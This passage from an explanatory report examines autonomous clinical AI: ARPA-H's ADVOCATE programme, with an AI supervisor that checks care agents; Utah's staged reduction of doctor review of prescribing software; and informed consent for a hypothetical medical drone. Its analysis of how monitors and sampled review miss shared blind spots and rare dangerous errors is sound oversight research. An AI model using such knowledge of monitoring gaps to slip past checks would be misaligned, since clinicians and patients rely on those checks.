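If people are slow and their attention fades, a second machine might do the checking. The largest public attempt at this is the Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE) programme from the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government agency that funds ambitious medical research. ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE* page describes plans to build AI agents that adjust heart patients' medicines, appointments, diet and exercise on their own, and an AI "overseer" that monitors those agents once they are in use.

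ARPA-H's call for proposals, *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), openly presents the supervisory agent as a way to move past the present arrangement, in which "providers need to review and approve model outputs before clinical intervention". The supervisory agent would examine what the patient enters and what the care agent proposes, and estimate the urgency, the risk of acting or not acting, and how uncertain the care agent's reasoning is. It would then let the action proceed or send it to a clinician. The supervisory agent could also order a hard stop and switch to a safe mode if the care agent's reasoning deteriorated.

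| Target in the call for proposals | First phase (12 months) | Second phase (24 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Care agent's serious error rate | Below 5% | Below 3% |
| Supervisor's ability to judge the care agent's accuracy | Above 85% | Above 95% |
| Supervisor's ability to judge urgency and risk | Above 90% | Above 97% |
| Supervisor's response time | Under 3 seconds | Under 1 second |

ARPA-H later amended the call, so the contracts may contain different figures. According to the consultancy EverGlade's guide to one amendment, *ARPA-H's ADVOCATE Program*, a high degree of automation was a primary consideration in judging proposals for both kinds of agent.

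An example with 10,000 decisions, 3% of which contain serious errors, shows what the second-phase targets might mean. If the supervisor catches 95% of those errors and wrongly flags 5% of the sound decisions, it sends 770 decisions to clinicians, including 285 of the 300 serious errors, and lets 15 through. This would be a real improvement on asking clinicians to read all 10,000. They would also have good reason to stay alert, because more than a third of the decisions they saw would contain serious errors.

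That result depends on the supervisor making different mistakes from the care agent. If a fifth of the serious errors came from a blind spot that both agents share, the number getting through would rise from 15 to 72. ARPA-H therefore requires the teams to develop and train the two agents independently, partly to stop the supervisor from simply agreeing with the care agent. But it excludes proposals to build a new foundation model, the large general model that such agents run on. It also has both kinds of agent use records from the same health systems. Two separately trained agents could still inherit the same error from a common base model. NOHARM's multi-model teams made gains with models from different companies, which suggests that the choice of base model matters.

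ARPA-H has since chosen six teams, in a programme worth up to $62.7 million over four years. Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc will build competing agents for patients with heart failure, and Duke University and Kaiser Permanente will test the technology in their health systems. Stanford University will build the supervisor, which will have three stages, each using more computing than the last: a filter for unusual outputs, a screen based on written rules, and an auditing agent that researches a decision in depth and explains each of its judgements.

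Two of the care agents also have an internal check. Updoc's agent can carry out an action only after rules written by clinicians validate it. Atman Health (2026) claims that its language model only reads records and talks to patients, while a separate engine with more than 9,000 explicit clinical criteria makes the treatment decisions. Fatigue doesn't affect such rules, and a doctor can read them, but like MYCIN's rules, they cover only the situations that somebody foresaw.

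The programme has reported no results. The companies building care agents must apply to the FDA within 24 months of their contracts, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the systems independently. Later studies are to assign patients at random to the agent or to usual care and count hospital admissions, deaths from heart disease and serious adverse events. Those outcomes would be far better evidence of safety than written cases. Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages the programme, expects the supervisor to be harder to build than the care agent, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*. In the same article, John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, says that autonomous heart care without clear physician oversight raises serious safety concerns.

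ADVOCATE is designed for outpatients whose doctors have prescribed the agent and whose medicines change over weeks, so a clinician can usually review a flagged decision before much harm occurs. The farm drone could carry a similar supervisor, and a one-second check would barely delay the man's treatment. The check might reveal that nobody had compared the blood pressure in his two arms. But if the radio link fails, the supervisor cannot send a doubtful case to a clinician. It can only allow or block the injection, using the same sensor readings as the drone.

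## Reducing physician review in stages: the Utah prescribing trials

Utah is testing on real patients whether doctors can gradually stop checking software's treatment decisions. At first, a doctor approves every prescription the software proposes. If the results are good enough, doctors review prescriptions only after the software has sent them, and eventually review only a sample. The software mostly renews medicines that people already take, though since October 2026 Utah has also let software start some acne treatments. These treatments are far milder than the farm drone's injection, but the trials also move from A2 to A3 on Liu and Liu's scale.

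### How the sandbox works

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product under agreed conditions while the state suspends certain rules. Utah's legislature created one in 2024, and a new Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in the state's Department of Commerce runs it. According to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that normally enforces a rule must also sign any agreement to suspend it. In medicine, that agency is usually the Division of Professional Licensing. Each agreement covers one company, one product and one set of tasks for up to 12 months. The Office may extend it, or end it at any time.

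Doctronic, a New York company with an online AI health assistant, signed the first prescribing agreement in October 2025. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all the parties signed despite its title. The Division promises not to act against the company for unlicensed practice as long as its software follows the agreed procedure for renewing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* mentions further exceptions to Utah's laws on scope of practice, professional conduct and telehealth prescribing. Utah can waive only its own rules, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

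### How Doctronic handles a renewal

A renewal goes through six steps:

1. Identity: the patient creates an account, agrees to take part and proves who they are through an outside verification company.
2. Prescription: the patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose, and checks that the name matches. It then searches Surescripts, a network of prescription records, in case a doctor has changed the dose since.
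3. Interview: a chatbot asks what the medicine is for, whether it is working, and whether the patient has new symptoms, side effects, allergies or illnesses. It also asks about any blood tests that the drug requires.
4. Interaction check: the software looks for dangerous combinations with the patient's other medicines and supplements.
5. Decision: the software applies clinical guidelines and either approves another 30, 60 or 90 days of the same drug at the same dose, or passes the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.
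6. Pharmacy: the pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

The software must escalate a case if Surescripts has a newer prescription with a different dose, if the facts conflict, or if the patient may be having a complication from the drug. Patients can also ask for a doctor at any point. They can renew each medicine only a limited number of times before seeing a clinician, in person or by video.

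This procedure avoids some of the errors that would endanger the man on the farm. He might tell a drone that he takes a "heart tablet", but a photograph of the bottle would identify it as a blood thinner. Surescripts can show that a prescription is out of date. The interview is less reliable, because a patient may believe that last year's blood test was fine when it wasn't.

Access to the patient's health record could catch that mistake. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require this access and compared its advantages with the information doctors ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair because many doctors renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, lists better requirements for health records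 and continuity of care among the improvements to the pilot.

### Which drugs the software may renew

The signed agreement lists 192 drugs and combinations, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma, along with contraceptives, vitamins and laxatives. It excludes controlled substances, which the law restricts because people may misuse them. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* adds that the pilot excludes injectables, ADHD medicines and pain management drugs. "Pain management drugs" must mean the stronger painkillers, because ibuprofen and naproxen are on the list.

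Some of the permitted drugs can still do serious harm. Apixaban and rivaroxaban are blood thinners, so renewing a prescription wrongly could contribute to a fatal bleed, and refusing one wrongly could leave a patient unprotected against a stroke. Glipizide, a diabetes tablet, can push blood glucose dangerously low.

The original list also included flecainide, which raised the death rate among heart attack survivors in CAST. It still has legitimate uses, but it may no longer be suitable for a patient who has had a heart attack since the last prescription. The interview would have to reveal the heart attack, and the software would have to identify it as relevant to the renewal. Utah has since removed flecainide from the list, along with butalbital, a potentially habit-forming sedative in some headache tablets.

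### Doctronic is still in phase 1

The agreement reduces the doctors' role in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

The state has since changed the rule for leaving phase 1. Each group of medicines now moves separately, once doctors have reviewed 250 prescriptions in that group and the Office has approved the move. This is a clear improvement, because 250 safe renewals of vitamin D are almost no evidence that blood thinners would be renewed safely. If the groups are the nine classes on the drug list, doctors would have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list could leave phase 1.

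The published agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often doctors agree with the software but sets no minimum rate. This is surprising because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says a tool ordinarily has to reach a numeric agreement rate before moving to lighter monitoring.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that seven months into the partnership, Doctronic was still in phase 1, with doctors reviewing its decisions. It also describes phase 2 as a check of 10% of cases, which doesn't match the agreement. The original 12-month term runs only to October 2026, and the Office has to decide on any extension.

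Many early reports gave the impression that doctors weren't involved. Becker's Hospital Review wrote in January 2026 that the software renewed prescriptions "without physician involvement", although the same article mentioned that doctors were reviewing the first 250 in each class. In April, Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* reported that Utah had let the system work "without human oversight". The Utah Department of Commerce's announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), added to the confusion by calling the system "autonomous". But the software was working at A2, and a doctor authorised every prescription. The results so far therefore come from supervised software and can't show how patients fare without supervision.

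### The first five months

Utah published the results of the first five months in May 2026. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed with it in 91% of cases. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Doctors judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

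For every 1,000 requests, those percentages work out as follows:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| The software recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed. | 655 |
| The first doctor wanted more information, but the second found the renewal appropriate. | 43 |
| Neither doctor found the renewal appropriate on the facts collected. | 22 |
| The software escalated the case and the doctor agreed. | 193 |
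| The software escalated the case and the doctor thought it overly cautious. | 87 |

The 22 renewals matter most for phase 2, when renewals like these would reach the pharmacy before a doctor had seen them. They were not necessarily dangerous. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives confirmatory lab results as an example of what the first doctors wanted.

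The 97% figure is generous because a renewal counts as appropriate if either doctor approves it. The second doctor reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the figure. If both doctors had reviewed every case and both had to approve, the figure could have been at most 91%. That is below the 95% that Utah requires in a separate acne pilot before doctors stop approving prescriptions in advance, though the two pilots may count agreement differently.

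Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, and their employer benefits if the software passes. The Office has started an independent review, which should be more credible. Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases, although Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, so we can't tell how precise the percentages are. The 91% agreement on recommended renewals would be compatible with a true rate of about 84% to 95% if there were 100 such renewals, or about 89% to 93% if there were 1,000.

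The doctors also judged each renewal on the facts that the software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a fainting spell, the software and both doctors could all wrongly approve the renewal. Agreement measures whether the software reaches the same decision as a doctor who reads the same transcript, but the Oxford study suggests that much of the danger comes from information missing from the transcript.

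In Doctronic's own earlier study of 500 urgent-care consultations, the software's treatment plans matched the doctors' in 99.2% of cases, although its top diagnosis matched in only 81%. Urgent care and renewals are different tasks, so the lower figure of 91% for renewals doesn't prove that the software got worse in real use. But the gap is a good reason not to accept a company's figure from one task as evidence of safety in another.

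The state called the excess caution welcome in a new system, which seems right. But Adam Oskowitz, a physician who co-founded Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would help some of the 87 patients per 1,000 whom the software escalated unnecessarily, but the software would probably also approve renewals for some patients it was right to escalate. Phase 1 tested the software before any such change, so a company that loosens it should have to repeat at least part of the test.

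### Nolla Health: starting a new treatment

A renewal continues a decision a doctor has already made. Nolla Health's software goes further by assessing patients with acne and recommending new prescriptions.

Utah lets the software prescribe only low-risk skin treatments, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. The software may not prescribe oral medicines, which rules out isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. It must block or escalate patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, who have organ impairment or another reason to avoid the drugs, or whose acne scores above 3.5 on a standard severity scale. The state calls these exclusions hard stops, but some depend on what the patient tells the software.

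| Stage | What doctors do | What the company needs to advance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two independent doctors approve every prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. | At least 95% agreement between doctors and software, and no missed hard stops, over hundreds of cases |
| 2 | Doctors review prescriptions every week, after they have gone out. | The state's FAQ gives no separate figure. |
| 3 | Doctors review at least 10% each month, plus every reported adverse event or disagreement. | |

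Stage 1 is stricter than Doctronic's first phase because the second doctor also sees the prescriptions that the first one approved. If a severe adverse event occurs at any stage, the company must report it within 24 hours and go back to having doctors approve everything.

The ban on missed hard stops is a better safeguard than the 95% requirement because it focuses on the errors most likely to hurt somebody. It can still be a weak test if few patients should trigger a hard stop. Suppose 300 people use the software and it should block 15 of them. Software that misses 18% of such patients would still have about a 5% chance of blocking all 15. The state would need to know how many patients should have triggered a hard stop, and it could add invented patients to the test to raise that number.

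Acne is a sensible place to start, because a patient whose skin reacts badly can usually stop using the cream. The Office states that it is less willing to test a use if a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo, and it has excluded emergency care from the pilots, so the farm drone would fail on both counts.

August AI, another company in the sandbox, may only renew prescriptions, under the same general rules as Doctronic. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the state approved three new pilots in October that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. Two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the experiment, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). The state has also asked the licensing board to help it evaluate about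 40 more proposals.

### What 250 safe cases can show

Suppose doctors review 250 of the software's renewals and find none that would have done serious harm. If the true rate of dangerous renewals is p, the chance of finding none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n, so statisticians treat 3/n as the highest rate reasonably compatible with finding none. This rule of thumb gave 3% for AMIE's 100 chats, and it gives 1.2% for 250 renewals.

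| Cases with no dangerous renewal | Highest plausible rate | Dangerous renewals per 100,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (end of phase 1 in the original agreement) | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 (end of phase 2) | 0.24% | 240 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The true rate may be far lower than these limits, or even zero, but 250 cases are too few to distinguish a very safe system from one that would endanger one patient in a hundred. That uncertainty hardly matters for a vitamin tablet, but for a blood thinner a state could reasonably ask for a few thousand cases before it drops prior review.

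The number of dangerous renewals the software proposed is a better guide to phase 2 than the number of safety incidents. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that neither Doctronic nor the public had notified the office of a serious safety incident. But doctors had authorised every prescription up to then, so any dangerous renewals they stopped would not have appeared as incidents. The early evidence on the software's proposals is mildly reassuring, because Doctronic rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at most.

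A clean record for a group of drugs can also hide a lack of evidence about one of them. If a drug makes up 1% of the renewals in its group, 250 prescriptions will include on average only two or three for that drug, with an 8% chance of including none. Under the new rule, flecainide could have moved to phase 2 mainly because the software was good at renewing blood pressure tablets. Requiring a minimum number of cases for each high-risk drug would prevent this, though rare drugs might take years to reach the minimum.

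### What a sample misses

In phase 3, doctors will read 5% to 10% of the renewals. If two dangerous prescriptions go out in a month and doctors read a random 10%, each has a 90% chance of going unread. The chance that both go unread is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

| Dangerous prescriptions in a month | Chance that a 5% sample includes none of them | Chance that a 10% sample includes none of them |
|---|---|---|
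| 1 | 95% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 81% |
| 10 | 60% | 35% |
| 29 | 23% | 5% |

There would have to be 29 dangerous prescriptions in a month for a 10% sample to have about a 95% chance of including at least one. The reviewing doctor must then recognise it as dangerous. If the doctor spots only 70% of the dangerous prescriptions in the sample, the chance of missing both of two dangerous prescriptions rises from 81% to about 86%.

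Sampling is much better at finding common faults than rare ones. Suppose the software renews 10,000 prescriptions a month and an update raises the share with some mistake from 1% to 3%. A 10% sample would contain about 30 mistakes instead of 10, and a competent reviewer would notice the increase. It probably makes sense to sample renewals of low-risk drugs and keep reviewing every renewal of the most dangerous ones. The blood-thinner class has only five drugs, so the extra work might be modest.

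Phase 3 would keep some human checks on each case. A pharmacist would still handle every prescription and might notice that two drugs clash, but would usually not know about a symptom the patient mentioned only to the chatbot. Patients can also stop taking a tablet that makes them ill. A late review can still help, because a doctor who finds a wrong 90-day renewal after a week can prevent most of the doses.

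### The dispute over the pilot

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter calling for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the pilot started. They also argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which somebody has to reassess the dose, the side effects and whether the medicine still works. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the board regards itself as best placed to judge whether a refill meets the standard of care. Zach Boyd, the Office's director, had told Fierce Healthcare that changing the boundaries between professions was his department's "core expertise".

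The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It argued mainly that the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor was reviewing every refill. It added that the board's role is advisory and that members should have raised the matter in a public meeting. Doctronic likewise cited physician oversight of every prescription in the first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*.

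That answer works for phase 1, but the board objected to software authorising refills independently, which begins in phase 2. The state promised to start phase 2 only after the software had proved consistently safe, and it invited the board to examine the data. The two sides have since formed a joint working group.

*Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), from the American consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, objects to the staged design because it makes human review "episodic rather than continuous". Michelle Mello, a Stanford law and health policy professor, warns of scope creep, in which a company changes an accepted product without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic hopes to add injectable diabetes and weight-loss drugs once it has shown the system is safe. The agreement requires the Office's written approval for changes to the proposal, so the risk of scope creep depends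 largely on how strictly the Office reviews them.

John Whyte of the American Medical Association said that AI used without physician input poses serious risks to patients and doctors. Critics worry that the software could miss a subtle symptom or drug interaction. They also worry that people with addictions could manipulate it to get drugs, but the ban on controlled substances greatly reduces this risk. An outside security test found that the system may be vulnerable to deliberate misuse, though the Office thinks serious harm to ordinary users is unlikely.

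The worry about subtle symptoms is harder to answer. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gives the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash while renewing a prescription. Doctronic's chatbot asks about new symptoms, so the patient may well report the rash, but the software then has to judge whether the drug caused it. The high rate of unnecessary escalations suggests that the software often refers such cases for review when uncertain, but it doesn't show how many cases the software wrongly fails to refer.

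Supporters reply that the present system also harms patients. All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county, and some have no provider at all. Someone whose blood pressure tablets run out may wait weeks for an appointment or go without. Doctronic charged $4 for a renewal at launch, and its software is available at night and in several languages. No published result supports Oskowitz's claim that it is "infinitely safer than a human doctor", but the software could still help patients overall if it prevented more harm from missed medicines than it caused through bad renewals.

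How much harm it could prevent is uncertain. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, attributes 125,000 preventable American deaths a year to people not taking their medicines. He attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. That would be 37,500 deaths, but his 30% includes people who can't afford their medicine, whom a faster renewal won't help much. Others stop because of side effects or because they feel well.

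About three months in, the Office acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit. It had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases. It plans to track whether patients refill their medicines on time, but the agreement doesn't provide for a comparison group, and people organised enough to photograph their pill bottles and complete an online interview might have refilled on time anyway.

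## Informed consent when a machine treats

Doctronic's patients in Utah agree to take part before the software does anything for them, and someone who enrols with Nolla Health for an acne cream can think it over for a week. The man on the farm has only minutes to decide, and he may never have heard of the drone. Even if its diagnosis were perfect, that would not mean he had consented to a needle in his arm.

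That permission normally comes from informed consent, a patient's voluntary agreement to treatment after learning its nature, risks and alternatives. It has four elements:

- Capacity: he can take in the relevant facts, weigh them and communicate a choice.
- Disclosure: he has received the facts that matter to the choice.
- Understanding: he has grasped what those facts mean for him.
- Voluntariness: he can refuse, and nobody pressures or deceives him.

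If the drone played a recorded warning in a language the patient barely speaks, it would disclose the risks, but he would not understand them. If it tells him that he will die without the injection, when it has calculated that he has a fair chance of surviving without it, he may understand every word and still not choose freely.

### How much a patient has to hear

Courts use two standards to decide how much a doctor must disclose. Under the older one, which the Kansas Supreme Court applied in 1960, a doctor must disclose what a reasonable doctor would in the same situation. Under the newer one, a doctor must disclose the risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably find significant. A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. adopted this standard in 1972, in the case of a young man who had back surgery without being told that it could paralyse him.

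Cohen (2020) reports in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* that American states divide about evenly between the two standards. Some states apply the duty to obtain informed consent only to surgery and other invasive procedures, so it may not always cover an injection. The professional standard is also hard to apply to a machine, because there is no established custom for disclosure by drones.

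The leading British case for the patient's standard is the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9% to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician knew this but did not tell her. The chance of a grave injury to the baby was small, and the obstetrician believed most women told of the risk would ask for a caesarean section, which she thought was against their interests. The shoulders did get stuck, and the baby suffered severe injuries.

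The court held that the doctor should have told her patient about the risk. Doctors must take reasonable care to disclose material risks, and they must explain any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. Percentages alone can't settle whether a risk is material, because that also depends on how the harm would affect this patient's life. A doctor can't satisfy the duty by reciting technical information or collecting a signature, because the purpose of the conversation is to help the patient understand.

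### What medical knowledge leaves out

Montgomery's obstetrician had the right medical facts, but she wrongly assumed that they settled a choice that partly depended on what her patient cared about.

Suppose a man with incurable cancer can choose between a drug that gives an average of 24 months of life with constant nausea and fatigue, and a second drug that gives 18 months with few side effects. If he considers a month with the side effects worth 0.8 of a good month, the first drug gives him the equivalent of 24 × 0.8 = 19.2 good months, so it is the better choice. At 0.7, it gives him only 16.8, so the second drug is better. The break-even value is 18/24, or 0.75.

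A database of every published trial would contain the 24 and the 18 but not his 0.8 or 0.7, because that number is a fact about him. Some preferences can't be expressed as such a number. A man whose daughter is getting married in 20 months may want whichever drug gives him the better chance of being at the wedding, however he feels that day.

A machine could try to predict his preference from what similar patients chose. That may be useful if he is unconscious and the machine would otherwise use a number its designers picked. But the prediction would be an average for people like him, and least reliable for patients near the break-even point, where small differences in preference change the answer.

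### Must the patient know that a machine decided?

Cohen, a law professor at Harvard, considers a different omission. A surgeon recommends removing a man's prostate and properly explains the operation and its risks, but she does not mention that an AI system analysed his records and recommended the operation. Cohen asks whether she has obtained informed consent.

Cohen argues from American case law that a doctor who doesn't mention using AI has probably still obtained informed consent. A doctor's recommendation draws on half-remembered lectures, journal articles and the last 30 patients, and no court expects her to list them all. AI advice seems to be another such source. A Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers, would be different because she would have no reason to trust it. But doctors prescribed aspirin long before anybody could explain how it worked, and good evidence that an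 opaque AI system improves decisions might similarly justify relying on it.

He sees a stronger case for disclosure when the patient asks, the system is opaque, it has an outsized role in the decision, or the hospital uses it to save money. Even then, he is not sure a court would agree.

The closest precedents for a machine that acts alone involve substitute surgeons. In *Perna v. Pirozzi*, a New Jersey man chose a particular urologist to remove his kidney stones, but two colleagues operated instead while the urologist was off duty. The state's Supreme Court held that the patient could sue because he had a right to know who would operate. An Oklahoma court later required a doctor to get consent before letting a non-doctor perform significant parts of an operation. Cohen finds the comparison to substitute surgeons strongest when the AI replaces the doctor completely.

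His general answer therefore does not carry over to the farm drone. It depends on a doctor who weighs the AI's advice and makes the recommendation, whereas on the farm the software's output is the whole decision. The man should know that no doctor is watching through the camera. He could reasonably assume that one is, because people fly many of today's medical drones and dispatchers talk to the callers. One could argue that this is unlike the deception in New Jersey because nobody would mistake a drone for a surgeon, but he could still be wrong about whether a doctor is watching.

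A more serious objection is that if the drone were better than most doctors, a prominent warning might frighten people into refusing treatment that would save them. Cohen points out that singling out AI for disclosure is not neutral, and that American states have often used special consent rules for abortion to discourage it. This is a good reason to word the notice calmly and to include the drone's success rate if anybody has measured it, but not to omit the notice, because Montgomery's obstetrician also withheld a fact for fear that patients would act on it.

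There is little direct evidence on what patients want to be told. In 2020, Cohen knew of no published study that tested whether mentioning AI changes people's decisions about a recommended treatment. The closest he found was a survey that the consultancy PwC reported in 2017. It asked more than 11,000 people in several countries whether they would let a robot operate on them instead of a doctor if studies had shown that the robot did it better.

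| | Willing to have minor surgery by robot | Willing to have major surgery by robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 73% | 69% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 27% |

In Britain, 58% of people surveyed were unwilling to have major surgery performed by a robot. The survey did not ask whether people wanted to be told that a machine was treating them, and it predates today's AI systems. But if more than half of the people in a country would refuse a robot they knew to be better, a reasonable patient there would probably care whether a person or a machine was treating him.

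### The alert man

If the man on the farm is alert, the drone needs his consent. Suppose it estimates a 95% probability of a heart attack. With the earlier illustrative figures, injecting 100 such men would save about three and kill two. The drone should tell him this, because any reasonable person would want to know it. It should also tell him the alternatives, which are measuring his blood pressure in both arms first or waiting for the ambulance.

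The conversation takes time, but in the earlier example the three-minute delay caused far fewer deaths than the wrong injections did. The UK Supreme Court considered a similar complaint about short consultations and answered that the law should oblige even hurried doctors to pause for the discussion.

The court accepts that a patient can decline to hear the risks, so the drone can treat him without explaining them if he tells it to go ahead. The court also lets a doctor withhold a risk if disclosing it would seriously harm the patient's health, but not just because the patient might then refuse treatment. A designer might use this exception to keep a frightened heart patient calm.

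The most dangerous case may be a patient who refuses an injection and then passes out. His refusal still stands because he was able to decide when he made it, and it was about this specific injection. Software that reassessed him from scratch every minute could classify him as an unconscious patient in an emergency and inject him. The drone therefore has to store a refusal as a lasting instruction. It also must not treat a conscious patient's silence as consent.

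### The confused man

Confused patients are harder to deal with than unconscious ones. Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E*, a guide for researchers, notes that emergency patients may be conscious but in shock, or may have too little time to think through the risks. Capacity to consent also depends on the decision. A man who has forgotten what day it is may still understand that an injection could make him bleed to death.

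The drone could ask the patient to explain the choice in his own words. If he says that the drug might clear his heart or might kill him, and that he would rather wait for his brother, he has probably understood, even if waiting seems unwise. If he agrees to everything, including two contradictory instructions, his "yes" means very little. Designers have to guard against both accepting a confused man's agreement and dismissing a clear refusal as confusion because it contradicts the software's recommendation. The second error is especially tempting when the makers measure success by survival.

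If the patient lacks capacity, a doctor would normally look for someone who can speak for him and otherwise give only treatment that can't wait. His answers to the drone's medical questions are also unreliable now, which weakens the case for the injection itself.

### The unconscious man and presumed consent

Doctors may treat an unconscious patient who needs urgent care. The Supreme Court called this necessity and left its exact limits for another case. American law also excuses a failure to disclose in an emergency. A common explanation is presumed consent. Nearly everyone would want treatment that might save their life, so doctors act as if the patient had agreed.

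The presumption of consent is very strong for a shock to a stopped heart, because the patient has almost nothing to lose. It is much weaker for an injection that saves three men in 100 and kills two. Only some people would take that gamble, and it is worse for an unconscious man because the drone has less information. The emergency exception removes the need to ask him, but it doesn't make the injection a good idea. People who would accept emergency treatment from a doctor also might not accept it from a machine that no doctor is watching.

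### Refusals made in advance

A known refusal overrides the presumption of consent. Adults with capacity may refuse treatment even if they will die without it, and many write an advance directive to record which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide. In the Canadian case *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), a doctor gave blood to an unconscious woman who had refused transfusions on a card identifying her as a Jehovah's Witness. The blood may well have saved her life, but the court upheld an award of damages against him.

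A machine could learn of a refusal in several ways, none of them reliable:

- It can ask the man while he is awake, provided that it arrives in time.
- Its camera can look for a bracelet or card, but the card may be in his wallet.
- A dispatcher can phone his family before the drone loses its link, but relatives may not know his wishes or may disagree about them.
- His operator can load his directive before take-off, but only if it knows who he is and has the current version.

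Even if the drone finds a document, a language model might read it too broadly or too narrowly. An order not to restart the patient's heart, for example, does not refuse every drug. If the drone finds nothing, the patient may never have refused treatment, or the document may be in a kitchen drawer.

Remote households could settle some questions of consent in advance. A doctor could explain the drone to them and record whether each person would accept the injection if they were alone and unconscious. That record would be better evidence than presuming consent, although people can change their minds and visitors would not have been asked.

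### Patients who don't know that a machine is involved

These safeguards are of little use to people who don't know that software is making decisions about them. Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, argue that patients in sub-Saharan Africa are already in this position. They focus on systems that analyse a patient's data and produce a diagnosis or an urgency rating for others to act on, with no mandatory human review beforehand.

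One of their three examples is CAD4TB, which looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. In an early study in Tanzania it scored 0.84, meaning that it ranked a random patient with tuberculosis above a random one without it 84% of the time. It is attractive mainly because it works where there are no radiologists. If it misses a case, the patient may go home untreated and infect others, without learning that no human looked at the X-ray. The other examples are eye and tuberculosis screening in Zambia and symptom-checking chatbots on mobile phones in Ghana.

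Brown and Yamoah want patients to be told, in their own language, that a computer has analysed their data. A sentence from a health worker or a symbol on a phone screen could be enough. They also want a right to human review. Every system should let a patient or clinician have a person check its result before anyone acts on it, and health services should refuse to buy systems that don't. Their third proposal is an explanation that patients can follow.

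The paper is conceptual and includes no interviews with patients. Part of its case is that published studies don't mention disclosure, but staff at the clinics may have told patients anyway. The right to human review also conflicts with the reason for using the software, because if there is no radiologist, the patient may have to wait weeks for a review. The authors leave the feasibility of such reviews for later research. On the farm, a right to human review would in practice be a right to refuse the drone and wait for a doctor, which is still worth having, but only if the man knows about it.

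### Disclosure laws in American states

States have begun to require some of this disclosure. Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026) report in *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* that Congress had not passed any significant law on AI in healthcare by May 2026.

*California Assembly Bill 3030* (AGORA, 2024), in force since January 2025, covers hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. They must include a disclaimer that AI generated the message and tell the patient how to reach a person. The disclaimer goes at the start of a letter or email, on screen throughout a chat or video, and at the start and end of an audio message. No disclaimer is needed if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message.

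The law is about messages, so it is poorly suited to the farm drone. If a clinic's drone used a language model to tell the man that he was having a heart attack, it would have to identify the message as AI-generated. The law would not apply if the drone injected him without speaking, or if it played recorded sentences chosen by simple rules, because these are not generative AI. The instructions for reaching a person would be useless without a radio link.

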